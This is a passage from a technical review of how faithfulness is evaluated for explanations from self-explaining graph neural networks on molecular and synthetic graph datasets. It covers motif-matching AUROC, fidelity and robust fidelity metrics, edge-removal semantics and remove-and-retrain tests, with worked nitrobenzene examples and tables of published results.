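B-XAIC also tests explanations on molecules that lack the motif, where AUROC is undefined because there are no relevant atoms. Proszewska and colleagues reason that no atom should stand out in such a molecule, so they flag any score that lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the scores. The explanation gets 1 if no score is flagged and 0 otherwise.

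Toluene, for example, has no nitro group. Suppose its seven carbons score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.40. The middle half of the scores runs from 0.115 to 0.135, a width of 0.02, so any score below 0.085 or above 0.165 is an outlier. The carbon that scores 0.40 is an outlier, so the explanation fails the test. Many post-hoc explainers that located motifs well often failed this test.

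The rule suits soft scores better than hard masks. If a mask gives 1 to half the atoms and 0 to the rest, the middle half of the scores runs from 0 to 1 and no atom counts as an outlier, so a mask that highlights half of a motif-free molecule passes. If it gives 1 to only a fifth of the atoms, the middle half of the scores are all 0 and every highlighted atom is an outlier. A network like DIR, which always keeps a fixed share of the edges, would pass or fail depending on that share, regardless of what it highlighted. The rule also ignores the scale of the scores, so toluene would still fail if all its scores were divided by 100, although the mask would then mark nothing as important. Proszewska and colleagues describe the test as a minimum requirement, not a full measure of quality.

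### From a matching mask to a faithful one

When researchers treat motif recovery as evidence of faithfulness, they rely on an argument like this:

1. The motif determines the label.
2. The network predicts the label accurately.
3. So the network uses the motif.
4. The mask matches the motif.
5. So the mask shows what the network uses.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two, because the data may contain another feature that predicts the label equally well. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) identify this as the assumption behind evaluations that use motifs as the correct answer.

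BA-2Motifs has such a feature. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, noticed that its nodes have exactly 2 neighbours on average in every cycle graph and 2.08 in every house graph. A cycle has five edges and a house has six, so with the base and the connecting edge, the 25-node graphs have 25 and 26 edges. Each edge gives a neighbour to two nodes, so the averages are 50/25 and 52/25. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from the average number of neighbours, without recognising either shape.

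Fontanesi and colleagues trained three ordinary networks, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and then applied a post-hoc explainer. The explanations for GIN matched the motif perfectly (AUROC 1.00), while those for GESN, whose message-passing weights stay random, scored 0.78. They then counted a different set of nodes as the correct explanation: those with more than three neighbours, which raise the average number of neighbours. GESN's score rose to 1.00 and GIN's fell to 0.41.

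The second rule certainly exists, because it follows from counting edges. It is less certain that GESN used it, since the evidence comes from a post-hoc explainer that could be wrong. If GESN did use it, scoring against the motif would penalise a correct explanation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Faber and colleagues had described several such problems in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they still recommended synthetic data, because deletion tests also have problems when either of two motifs is enough for the label. But they argued that the existing datasets did not allow a fair comparison, and they built three new ones.

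A network with two classes needs to recognise only one of them. On BA-2Motifs, it can detect houses and predict "cycle" whenever it finds none. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) reports a self-explaining network, built from decision trees, that learned to treat cycles as "not houses". For such a network, a mask over the cycle would match the planted motif perfectly and still be unfaithful, because the network never checked for a cycle. Readers can follow every step of the decision trees' computation, so this is stronger evidence than a post-hoc explainer could give, although it concerns one unusual architecture on synthetic graphs.

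Redundant evidence causes the opposite error, a low score for a good explanation. Suppose a network needs only one nitrogen–oxygen bond to recognise a nitro group, and its mask gives that bond 0.95 and every other bond in nitrobenzene 0.05. The highlighted bond scores higher than all seven bonds outside the motif, but the other nitrogen–oxygen bond only ties with them. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 10.5/14, or 0.75. Penalising mask size during training makes such a mask more likely. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) similarly notes that when a graph has several valid explanations, comparing against only one of them can make a good explanation look weak.

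The house in BA-2Motifs is an extreme case because it is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, and that edge is the only difference between the two classes. A mask that gave this edge the highest score and tied the other 25 would identify exactly what separates a house from a cycle, but its AUROC would be only 0.58.

A high score can also come from a trivial method. Faber and colleagues warned that marking the nearest nodes might do well on some datasets. In BA-2Motifs, the edge counts imply that the random base contains no cycles. An extractor could therefore get a perfect score in both classes by marking every edge that lies on a cycle, without distinguishing the house motif from the cycle motif. GSAT's score of 0.99 is compatible with such an extractor.

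The argument also fails if the network predicts badly, because there is then little reason to think it uses the motif. Miao and colleagues tested a version of GSAT that starts from an already trained network. On the strongly biased Spurious-Motif data, its masks matched the motif with an AUROC of 0.84, but it classified only 40% of the graphs correctly, where guessing among three classes would give 33%. Either the classifier could not interpret the marked motif, or it based its answers on something else. Accuracy can also drop sharply while the masks stay nearly as good. When they removed the random noise from another version of GSAT, on the less biased data, accuracy fell from 69% to 52%, while the AUROC only fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

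Poor training can be hard to spot when one class is rare. Proszewska and colleagues report that GIN scores 93% on B-XAIC's ring-size task, measured by weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. But 94% of the molecules have no large ring, so a network that always answered "no" would score about 92%. An explanation that misses the large ring may accurately describe a network that barely learned to find one.

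With MUTAG, the expected explanation may be wrong. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, measured how groups of atoms jointly affect a network's predictions of mutagenicity. They found that a nitro group together with the aromatic ring next to it was a strong indicator of mutagenicity, and cite experimental studies that agree. Nitrobenzene has this combination. A mask that gave all nine of its bonds the same high score might describe both the network and the chemistry well, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

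### When the data leave fewer alternatives

Adding hard negatives to the dataset can fix much of this. These molecules lack the motif but closely resemble molecules that have it, so most alternative rules will produce errors. If the task is to detect nitro groups, 4-nitrosophenol would be a good hard negative for nitrobenzene. It has the same atoms and the same number of bonds, but one of its oxygens is on the opposite side of the ring. Counting atoms or averaging the number of neighbours cannot distinguish the two. Matuszek and colleagues select hard negatives automatically by finding molecules that share at least half of the motif's local atom patterns, although they use them to check networks with hand-set rules.

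Fontanesi and colleagues' results offer some support for this reply. In another of their synthetic datasets, HouseColors, the colour of the attached houses determines the class, and the average number of neighbours covers the same range in both classes, so the shortcut is unavailable. Their two more reliable explainers matched the expected motif there with an AUROC of at least 0.94 for all three networks, including GESN.

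B-XAIC has direct evidence from molecules. Proszewska and colleagues replaced the motif's atoms with carbon, kept the old labels, and measured GIN's F1 score again. If the network depends on those atoms, it should stop recognising the positives:

| Task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogen | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 94.0 | 39.6 |

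This is convincing for the three tasks about single elements. The indole result is weaker than it looks. Replacing indole's atoms with carbon changes only the nitrogen, because the other eight heavy atoms are already carbon, so the test shows that the network depends on the nitrogen but not that it recognises the two rings. For PAINS, the network still recognised many positives after the change, so it must have used something other than the identity of the replaced atoms, perhaps the shape of the pattern or its usual surroundings.

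They also generated artificial molecules from random combinations of atoms, which removes the usual surroundings of a motif in drug-like compounds. GIN still scored at least 98% on boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole. A network that relied on those surroundings should have done much worse. This makes Step 3 of the argument reasonable for those four tasks, but they didn't run this test for PAINS or the two ring tasks.

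A further experiment suggests that PAINS is the doubtful case. For small molecules, Proszewska and colleagues ran GIN on every subset of the atoms and computed each atom's exact Shapley value, which is its average effect on the output. Ranking atoms by Shapley value gave a mean AUROC of 1.00 for boron but 0.77 for PAINS, and only 0.10 for one PAINS molecule. The network had an F1 score of 93% on these PAINS molecules. Because the Shapley values are exact, estimation error cannot explain the mismatch. The network may have been using other atoms, or its output may have been abnormal for molecules with most of their atoms missing. Proszewska and colleagues accept that they cannot fully guarantee that a network relies only on the intended substructure.

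Even with ideal data, a self-explaining network's classifier may get its information from low-weight bonds in the complement. Hard negatives can't rule this out, because they can only show that the prediction as a whole depends on the motif. A high AUROC therefore supports only the claim that the extractor can locate the pattern the dataset's maker intended. It becomes evidence of faithfulness only if other tests show that the network needs the pattern and that the classifier gets it from the marked atoms.

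A low AUROC is even harder to interpret, because the network may have learned another rule, needed only part of the motif or failed to learn the task. It counts against the explanation only when the network's rule is known. For boron the rule is nearly known, since GIN recognised no positives once the boron was gone. If a self-explaining network behaved the same way but its mask ranked the carbons above the boron, the mask would be hard to defend.

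## What happens when the highlighted atoms, or all the others, are removed?

Removal tests do not need a planted motif. The tester deletes part or all of either the explanation subgraph or its complement, runs the network again and measures how much the prediction changes.

### What each metric removes

This table follows the comparison that Azzolin and colleagues made in their study of faithfulness measures:

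| Metric | What it estimates | What the tester does | What the tester measures | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | sufficiency | erases the features of the complement | distance between the old and new probabilities | low |
| Fidelity minus | sufficiency | deletes the whole complement | change in the prediction | low |
| Robust fidelity minus | sufficiency | deletes random edges of the complement, many times | average change in the prediction | low |
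| Probability of sufficiency | sufficiency | weakens the complement's features using the mask scores | how often the label stays the same | high |
| Fidelity plus | necessity | deletes the whole explanation | change in the prediction | high |
| Robust fidelity plus | necessity | deletes random edges of the explanation, many times | average change in the prediction | high |
| Probability of necessity | necessity | weakens the explanation's features using the mask scores | how often the label changes | high |

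Papers do not use the names "fidelity plus" and "fidelity minus" consistently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) calls fidelity plus "sufficiency". *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes fidelity plus as how well the important part preserves the prediction, and fidelity minus as the effect of removing that part. Readers have to check the formula to know whether a high score is good.

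Suppose a network gives nitrobenzene a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, and its explanation is the three nitro bonds. With those bonds deleted, the probability is 0.30. With only those bonds left, it is 0.60. (All these numbers are invented.) Then

fidelity plus = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

fidelity minus = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

Some papers instead count changes in the predicted label. By that measure, the same explanation gets a perfect 1 when the nitro bonds are deleted, because the label flips, and a perfect 0 when the ring bonds are deleted, because it doesn't.

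Unfaithfulness compares the full set of probabilities, using a distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the tester deletes the ring bonds outright, it is

1 − exp( −[ 0.90 log(0.90/0.60) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.40) ] ) = 0.20

For robust fidelity plus, suppose the tester deletes each of the three nitro bonds with a probability of 10%. The probability of "mutagenic" falls by 0.50 if one bond is deleted (24.3% of draws), 0.55 if two are (2.7%) and 0.60 if all three are (0.1%), so the average drop over all draws is 0.14. That is less than a quarter of the ordinary fidelity plus, although the network and the explanation are the same.

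### Comparing explanations with random subgraphs

These scores need a baseline because even a random explanation can score high. Suppose the network's label flips whenever nitrobenzene loses a nitro bond, but never when it loses only ring bonds. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine bonds, and 64 of them include a nitro bond. Deleting three bonds at random would therefore flip the label 76% of the time, giving a random explanation a fidelity plus of 0.76.

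Christiansen and colleagues supplied this baseline for four self-explaining networks: GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, a prototype network that compares the vectors of individual nodes with its prototypes. The two versions, PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T, learn their prototypes with two different methods taken from image recognition. They tested the networks on two sets of molecules, BBBP and MUTAG, and two sets of synthetic graphs, BA-2Motifs and BaMS. In BaMS, the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two of three shapes (a house, a wheel and a grid).

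They trained each network five times and scored every explanation alongside a random subgraph of the same size. Both fidelity metrics counted changes of label. In each pair below, the first number is for the network's explanation and the second is for the random subgraph:

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Fidelity minus (lower is better) | Fidelity plus (higher is better) |
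|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (molecules) | GISST | 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| | PIGNN+P | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| | PIGNN+T | 0.86 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| | ProtGNN | 0.85 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | GISST | 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| | PIGNN+P | 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
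| | PIGNN+T | 0.84 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| | ProtGNN | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | GISST | 0.98 | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| | PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| | PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| BaMS (synthetic) | GISST | 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
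| | PIGNN+P | 0.96 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| | PIGNN+T | 0.92 | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |

The table omits ProtGNN on the synthetic sets, where its accuracy was only 51% and 64% and Christiansen and colleagues considered its scores unreliable.

On BBBP, PIGNN+P's explanations clearly carried information. Keeping only the explanation changed 7% of the model's labels, while keeping only a random subgraph changed 20%. GISST did worse than random on all three metrics, but its unfaithfulness varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.15) that the gap between its 0.22 and the random baseline's 0.15 may be chance. Christiansen and colleagues write that GISST's unfaithfulness was 45% worse than random on BaMS, but in their table only the BBBP results match that description.

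ProtGNN's explanations get the best possible unfaithfulness score on MUTAG, 0.00, but so do random subgraphs. The network's probabilities hardly changed whichever atoms were removed. Keeping only the explanation still flipped 10% of the predicted labels, which can happen if the probabilities were already close to 50%. A network whose probabilities change so little will get an excellent unfaithfulness score whatever it highlights. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns more generally against comparing such scores across networks, because networks differ in their output scales and decision boundaries.

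For the molecules, the explanations beat random subgraphs in 17 of the 24 comparisons, but the margin exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations in only ten, seven of them on BBBP. MUTAG is a weak test because a tenth of its 188 molecules is about 19, so a single molecule can change a fidelity score by 0.05. Overall, the comparisons suggest that most of these explanations contain more of what the network needs than a random subgraph does, but often not much more.

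The explanations were also more sufficient than necessary, though Christiansen and colleagues mistakenly state the reverse in their text. On the molecules, deleting the explanation never flipped more than half the labels on average, so the networks could often make the same prediction without it.

The strangest result came from PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs, where it classified every graph correctly. Deleting its explanations changed only 1% of the predicted labels, while keeping only the explanations changed 59%, so the rest of each graph would have made a better explanation. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype network's explanation may be faithful to its prototypes, and that the error arises when the network translates those prototypes into nodes and edges.

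Another possible reason is that PIGNN+P gives every badly damaged graph the same label. Random subgraphs gave it exactly 0.50 on both fidelity metrics, with no variation between runs, and a constant label would produce that score because the two classes are the same size. On BaMS, all four of its fidelity scores were 0.54, again without variation. If the network does label damaged graphs this way, these scores don't depend on what the explanations contain.

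### Predictions for impossible molecules

The main objection to removal tests is that they can give the network inputs unlike anything it saw in training. Suppose an explanation marks three neighbouring carbons in nitrobenzene's ring. To compute fidelity minus, the tester removes every other atom and gives the network the remaining chain of three carbons. Their features may still record them as aromatic, a property that carbon atoms have only as part of certain rings, so no such molecule can exist. If the prediction changes, the missing atoms may have mattered, or the network may be unreliable on such fragments.

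Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) make this objection about the MUTAG dataset in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. The expected explanation in MUTAG is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group, which form a far smaller graph than the molecules in the dataset. A network that is accurate on whole molecules may not give a meaningful output for those two bonds alone.

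The network's response to a fragment is a fact about the network, and strict sufficiency covers every alteration, however odd. But a chemist wants to know how the prediction would change for a compound that someone could make.

Removing atoms creates an additional problem for self-explaining networks, because the extractor may select a different explanation for the altered molecule. A poor sufficiency score shows that the atoms outside the explanation influence the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the extractor or the classifier is responsible.

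Robust fidelity reduces the problem by deleting only a few edges at a time, which keeps the altered graph close to the original. The tester deletes each edge of the explanation (for robust fidelity plus) or of the complement (for robust fidelity minus) with probability α and averages the score over many draws. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary fidelity, while setting it to 0 leaves the graph unchanged, so every explanation scores zero. α therefore has to be small enough to keep the graphs realistic but large enough to affect the prediction.

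Zheng and colleagues tested the idea with α = 0.1 on ordinary networks. They took the expected motif and damaged it to varying degrees, by removing up to 90% of its edges and adding up to 90% of the others. They then checked whether each metric ranked the less damaged explanations higher. In this table of rank correlations, a perfect metric would get −1 for fidelity plus and 1 for fidelity minus:

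| Data | Network | Fidelity plus | Robust fidelity plus | Fidelity minus | Robust fidelity minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | GIN | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Ordinary fidelity worked well for GIN on MUTAG but was almost useless for GCN, another standard graph network, so the severity of the problem depends on the network. The robust versions ranked the explanations perfectly in all four cases. They failed on Tree-Grid, a synthetic task about labeling single nodes, where both versions of fidelity ranked GIN's explanations in almost exactly the wrong order.

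This experiment uses the planted or expected motif as its standard, so strictly speaking it measures plausibility. But robust fidelity is computed from the network's outputs alone, and it probably wouldn't track the nitro group so closely on MUTAG unless the networks responded to that group.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with several of the same authors, calls robust fidelity a partial solution. A network may be unreliable even after a slight change, and deleting a tenth of a very large explanation still removes many edges. The researchers tested the metrics on images, time series and text by adding increasing noise to an explainer's output and checking whether the scores reflected it. For one of two explainers on the CIFAR-100 image set, the correlation should have been −1, but it was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity plus and 0.20 for the robust version. Other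 researchers retrain the network on damaged inputs, but they are then testing a different network from the original.

### Why irrelevant bonds can go unpunished

Zheng and colleagues also concede that robust fidelity still lets an explanation get a perfect score by including the whole graph, which is an older problem. Deleting the explanation then changes the prediction as much as any deletion could, and nothing outside it is left to delete. Their experiment could not expose this weakness because they calculated each correlation among explanations with the same share of added edges, and then averaged the results.

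Azzolin and colleagues proved that fidelity plus, robust fidelity plus and the probability of necessity share a flaw. If an explanation contains the relevant edges, adding any number of truly irrelevant ones leaves all three scores unchanged.

Suppose only nitrobenzene's three nitro bonds affect the prediction. Fidelity plus deletes the whole explanation, so it removes all three no matter how many ring bonds the explanation also includes. Robust fidelity plus deletes each bond in the explanation independently with a set probability. If that probability is 30%, the chance of deleting at least one nitro bond is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and the number of ring bonds doesn't change it.

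Deleting a fixed number of bonds works better. If the tester always deletes two bonds from the explanation, every ring bond in it makes a nitro bond less likely to be hit. For an explanation with n bonds, including all three nitro bonds, the chance of missing them all is the number of pairs among the n − 3 ring bonds divided by the number of pairs among all n. The table gives the chance of deleting at least one nitro bond:

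| Explanation | Delete everything | Delete each bond with probability 30% | Delete two bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nitro bonds | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Nitro bonds and three ring bonds | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| All nine bonds | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Much of the benefit is lost if the number of deletions grows with the size of the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues simulated an explanation with five relevant edges and deleted a fixed percentage of its edges. The chance of deleting a relevant edge stayed roughly the same as they added irrelevant ones.

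The flaw also appears in trained networks. When GSAT's explanations on the synthetic Motif2 graphs tripled in size, necessity with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34, but robust fidelity plus rose from 18 to 21. Azzolin and colleagues also tested GSAT and LECI on LBAPcore, a large set of molecules from chemical assays. Robust fidelity plus gave larger explanations similar or higher scores, while the fixed-number version tended to give them lower ones.

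A high fidelity plus is therefore no evidence that an explanation is concise. Christiansen and colleagues' baseline helps correct for size, because its random subgraph is as large as the explanation and gets the same advantage.

### Different alterations, different rankings

On Motif2, GSAT and LECI swapped places when Azzolin and colleagues changed the permitted alterations, but the gaps were small. The results for CIGA, another network with an extractor and a classifier, are more striking. The experiment used test graphs whose motifs were attached to either familiar types of base or a new one. The scores are for sufficiency, out of 100:

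| Bases | Alteration of the complement | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | delete edges | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| Familiar | delete edges or swap in another graph's complement | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| New | delete edges | 88 | 79 | 86 |
| New | delete edges or swap in another graph's complement | 83 | 76 | 85 |

CIGA came last on the familiar bases, but on the new ones it came second with deletions alone and first when swaps were allowed. Its lead over LECI is within the variation between runs, but its rise from 65 to 85 is much larger than that variation.

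That rise does not mean CIGA became more trustworthy. On the new bases it classified only 46% of the graphs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three classes. A network can get a high sufficiency score because its output barely changes with the input, so sufficiency needs to be read alongside necessity and accuracy.

On Motif-Size, another synthetic set, the order also changed between familiar and new graphs, but not between the two kinds of alteration. The order never changed on graphs made from images of digits. Azzolin and colleagues did not run this comparison on molecules, so we don't know how often the order would change for them.

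*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that even "delete this bond" can mean two things. The tester can take the bond out of the graph, or leave it there and block the messages that pass along it. In a layer where each atom averages its neighbours' messages, the nitrogen in nitrobenzene has three neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/3. Taking the carbon–nitrogen bond out of the graph raises the weight of the two oxygens' messages to 1/2 each, while blocking only the carbon's message leaves them at 1/3. In a network that adds messages up without such weights, like GIN, the two methods give the same result.

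Di Mauro and colleagues used a post-hoc explainer to build two rankings of the edges, one for each method of removal, and then scored both rankings with both methods. Their nine datasets included four sets of molecules. GCN and GATv2 both weight messages by their surroundings, and for these networks they could assess 11 combinations of dataset and network. In ten, how the two rankings compared depended on the scoring method, and in nine of those, each ranking did better when scored with the method it was built for. For GIN, the two methods agreed almost exactly on all nine datasets.

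These were ordinary networks, but the ambiguity matters for self-explaining ones too. Their masks usually weaken or block messages, while most removal tests take bonds out of the graph. If the classifier weights messages by their surroundings, a bond with a score of 0 and a missing bond are different inputs. An explanation may then score worse on a removal test because of a change that the mask never makes.

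### Removing prototypes instead of atoms

Testers can avoid broken molecules by removing something inside the network. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, did this with ProtGNN and PGIB, a prototype network that also uses a subgraph of each molecule directly. They ranked the prototypes by how differently they weighed on the classes, and either masked the top quarter or masked everything else. They did the same to the subgraphs in their own network, GraphOracle. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the correct label, in percentage points over five runs:

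| Molecules | Network | Top quarter masked (higher is better) | Only the top quarter kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| | PGIB | 0.3 | 21.5 |
| | GraphOracle | 32.4 | 0.2 |
| Mutagenicity | ProtGNN | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PGIB | 1.7 | 14.4 |
| | GraphOracle | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| BACE | ProtGNN | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| | PGIB | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| | GraphOracle | 25.7 | 0.1 |

PGIB's prototypes did poorly on MUTAG. Masking the most important ones hardly affected the prediction, but keeping only those made it much worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the direct route from the molecule's own subgraph, which lets the network predict without relying much on its prototypes.

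ProtGNN's result on Mutagenicity, a larger set of molecules than MUTAG, is harder to interpret. Its accuracy was 80%, yet neither masking the top prototypes nor masking all the others made any real difference. If many prototypes are near-copies of one another, the remaining ones could substitute for those masked, so masking a few would reveal little even if the network relies on them as a group.

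GraphOracle's good scores should also be treated with some caution, because its inventors designed the test. The test masks features that record how similar the whole molecule's vector is to each subgraph's vector. Masking the feature for a nitro group therefore leaves the group in the molecule, where it still affects every other similarity. The test shows that the prediction depends on certain internal features, but not that it depends on the atoms a chemist would see highlighted.

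*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025) introduces SEAL, which has the same gap. SEAL cuts a molecule into fragments, computes one number for each, and adds these numbers and a constant to get its output. A tester can therefore remove a fragment's number without creating an impossible molecule, and the output changes by exactly that number. But this would be true whatever the number was based on. Atoms exchange messages across fragment boundaries before the network computes the numbers, so a ring's number can still reflect the nitro group next to it. SEAL's training can penalise such messages, but for B-XAIC's PAINS task, the paper's selection procedure set the penalty to zero.

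## Does retraining after removal make the test fairer?

A prediction can change after a deletion because the deleted atoms mattered, or because the network has never seen such a damaged molecule. Training a new network on damaged molecules should separate these causes, since the damage is then familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this for images and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Applied to molecules, it has five steps:

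1. Rank the atoms of every training and test molecule by their scores in the explanation.
2. Delete the same top share of atoms from each molecule, for instance 30%.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the damaged training molecules, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test molecules.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen atoms, and compare the two accuracies.

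Nitrobenzene has nine heavy atoms, so deleting the top-ranked 30% removes about three. If the explanation ranks the nitro group highest, this deletion leaves only the ring. The explanation passes if accuracy falls more than it does after random deletion.

On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Hooker and colleagues' network classified 77% of intact images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 64%, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs, not lost information. Three common post-hoc explainers had seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining, deleting the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy less than deleting random ones.

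The reverse test, "keep and retrain", trains the new network on the explanations alone. For nitrobenzene, the explanation might be only the nitrogen and two oxygens. High accuracy now counts in the explanation's favour. Hooker and colleagues found that this test barely distinguished between explainers. This may be because almost any selection of pixels will do fairly well, given that a random tenth of them is enough for 64% accuracy on ImageNet.

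### What the network uses and what the data contain

Removing atoms without retraining measures how much a particular network depends on them, while retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, similarly describes ROAR (remove and retrain) as more of an indicator of whether an explanation finds the dataset's key features.

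The two measurements come apart when a molecule has two groups that predict the label equally well. 1-Bromo-4-nitrobenzene is nitrobenzene with a bromine atom on the opposite side of the ring. Suppose half the molecules in a dataset are mutagenic, all of these have both a nitro group and a bromine atom, and the other molecules have neither. The network predicts from the nitro group alone. If nothing else distinguishes the classes and the deletions leave no trace, the accuracies are:

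| Atoms marked and deleted | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 50% | 100%, using the bromine |
| Bromine | 100% | 100%, using the nitro group |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

The first explanation is faithful, but it fails ROAR because the retrained network uses the bromine instead. It does no better than the second explanation, which marks an atom the original network doesn't use. Only the third explanation passes, even though it includes that unused atom.

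Hooker and colleagues recognised the problem of redundant features and recommended testing several levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is deleted. In this example, accuracy would drop once the bromine is deleted. But the original network doesn't use the bromine, so a faithful explanation could rank it anywhere below the nitro group.

They also advised that when a model selects its own features, the tester should first delete whatever the model is known to ignore, so that the new model cannot use it. This advice is hard to apply to a self-explaining network with a hard mask. If the tester first deletes the atoms outside the explanation, deleting the explanation as well leaves an empty molecule, and every explanation passes. If the tester leaves those atoms in place, the new network can learn from atoms that the original classifier never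 received. The extractor did process them, though, so the original network may not have ignored them.

### Retraining on real molecules

No published study appears to have deleted a self-explaining molecular network's explanations and then retrained that network. The closest test comes from Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*. They included GSAT's masks among the explanations, but the networks they retrained were ordinary ones, mainly GIN. They also fine-tuned, meaning that they continued training an existing network instead of starting again. (*Zorro* (2021) had already used ROAR with graph networks.)

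Their molecular datasets were BBBP, the benzene task and a version of MUTAG with 2,951 compounds, rather than the 188 in the version described earlier. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the bonds, fine-tuned the network at each level and measured its accuracy. For comparison, they deleted bonds at random, in the order of the expected explanation, and in the reverse of that order.

Fine-tuning did correct for unfamiliar inputs. On MUTAG, deleting the supposedly irrelevant bonds before the others lowered the original network's accuracy but not the fine-tuned network's. The fine-tuned network also lost little accuracy when bonds were deleted at random, scoring 85% with half of them removed, compared with 91% on intact molecules.

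This resilience makes the test weak. On MUTAG, deleting random bonds did about as much harm as deleting the nitro and amino groups. Among the molecular datasets, the test clearly separated the expected explanation from a random one only on the benzene task. GSAT's masks performed about as well as both baselines, while several post-hoc explainers did worse than random. GSAT's result is therefore hard to treat as evidence for or against it, at least on MUTAG, where the correct explanation would not have beaten a random one either.

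Amara and colleagues report that deleting 90% of MUTAG's bonds, starting with those in the expected nitro and amino groups, lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by 0.18, but elsewhere they put the same drop at 28%. We can learn little about those groups from either figure, because the groups contain only 4% of the bonds and nearly all the deleted bonds lay outside them. For this dataset, Amara and colleagues recommend comparing explanations after deleting 10% of the bonds.

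They also tried setting the weights of bonds to zero instead of deleting the bonds, and the drop on MUTAG was then only 10%. Their version of GIN adds a bond's weight to the message instead of multiplying the message by it, so a bond with weight zero still carries information. A self-explaining network would have the same problem if its classifier added scores to messages, because a score of 0 would not block the message.

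### When the mask gives away the label

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of deletions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side, so a new network can still predict the label from the hole's position. The good explanation then fails ROAR because accuracy stays high.

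They split the information about the label in the altered image into three terms:

total = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − information the mask would still add

The first term, which the tester wants to measure, is the information about the label that the image contains beyond what is in the mask. The last term is the information about the label that the mask adds to the altered image. If the holes are visible, the altered image already shows the mask, so the last term is zero and all the mask's information about the label distorts the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, networks that received only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks that received the full images.

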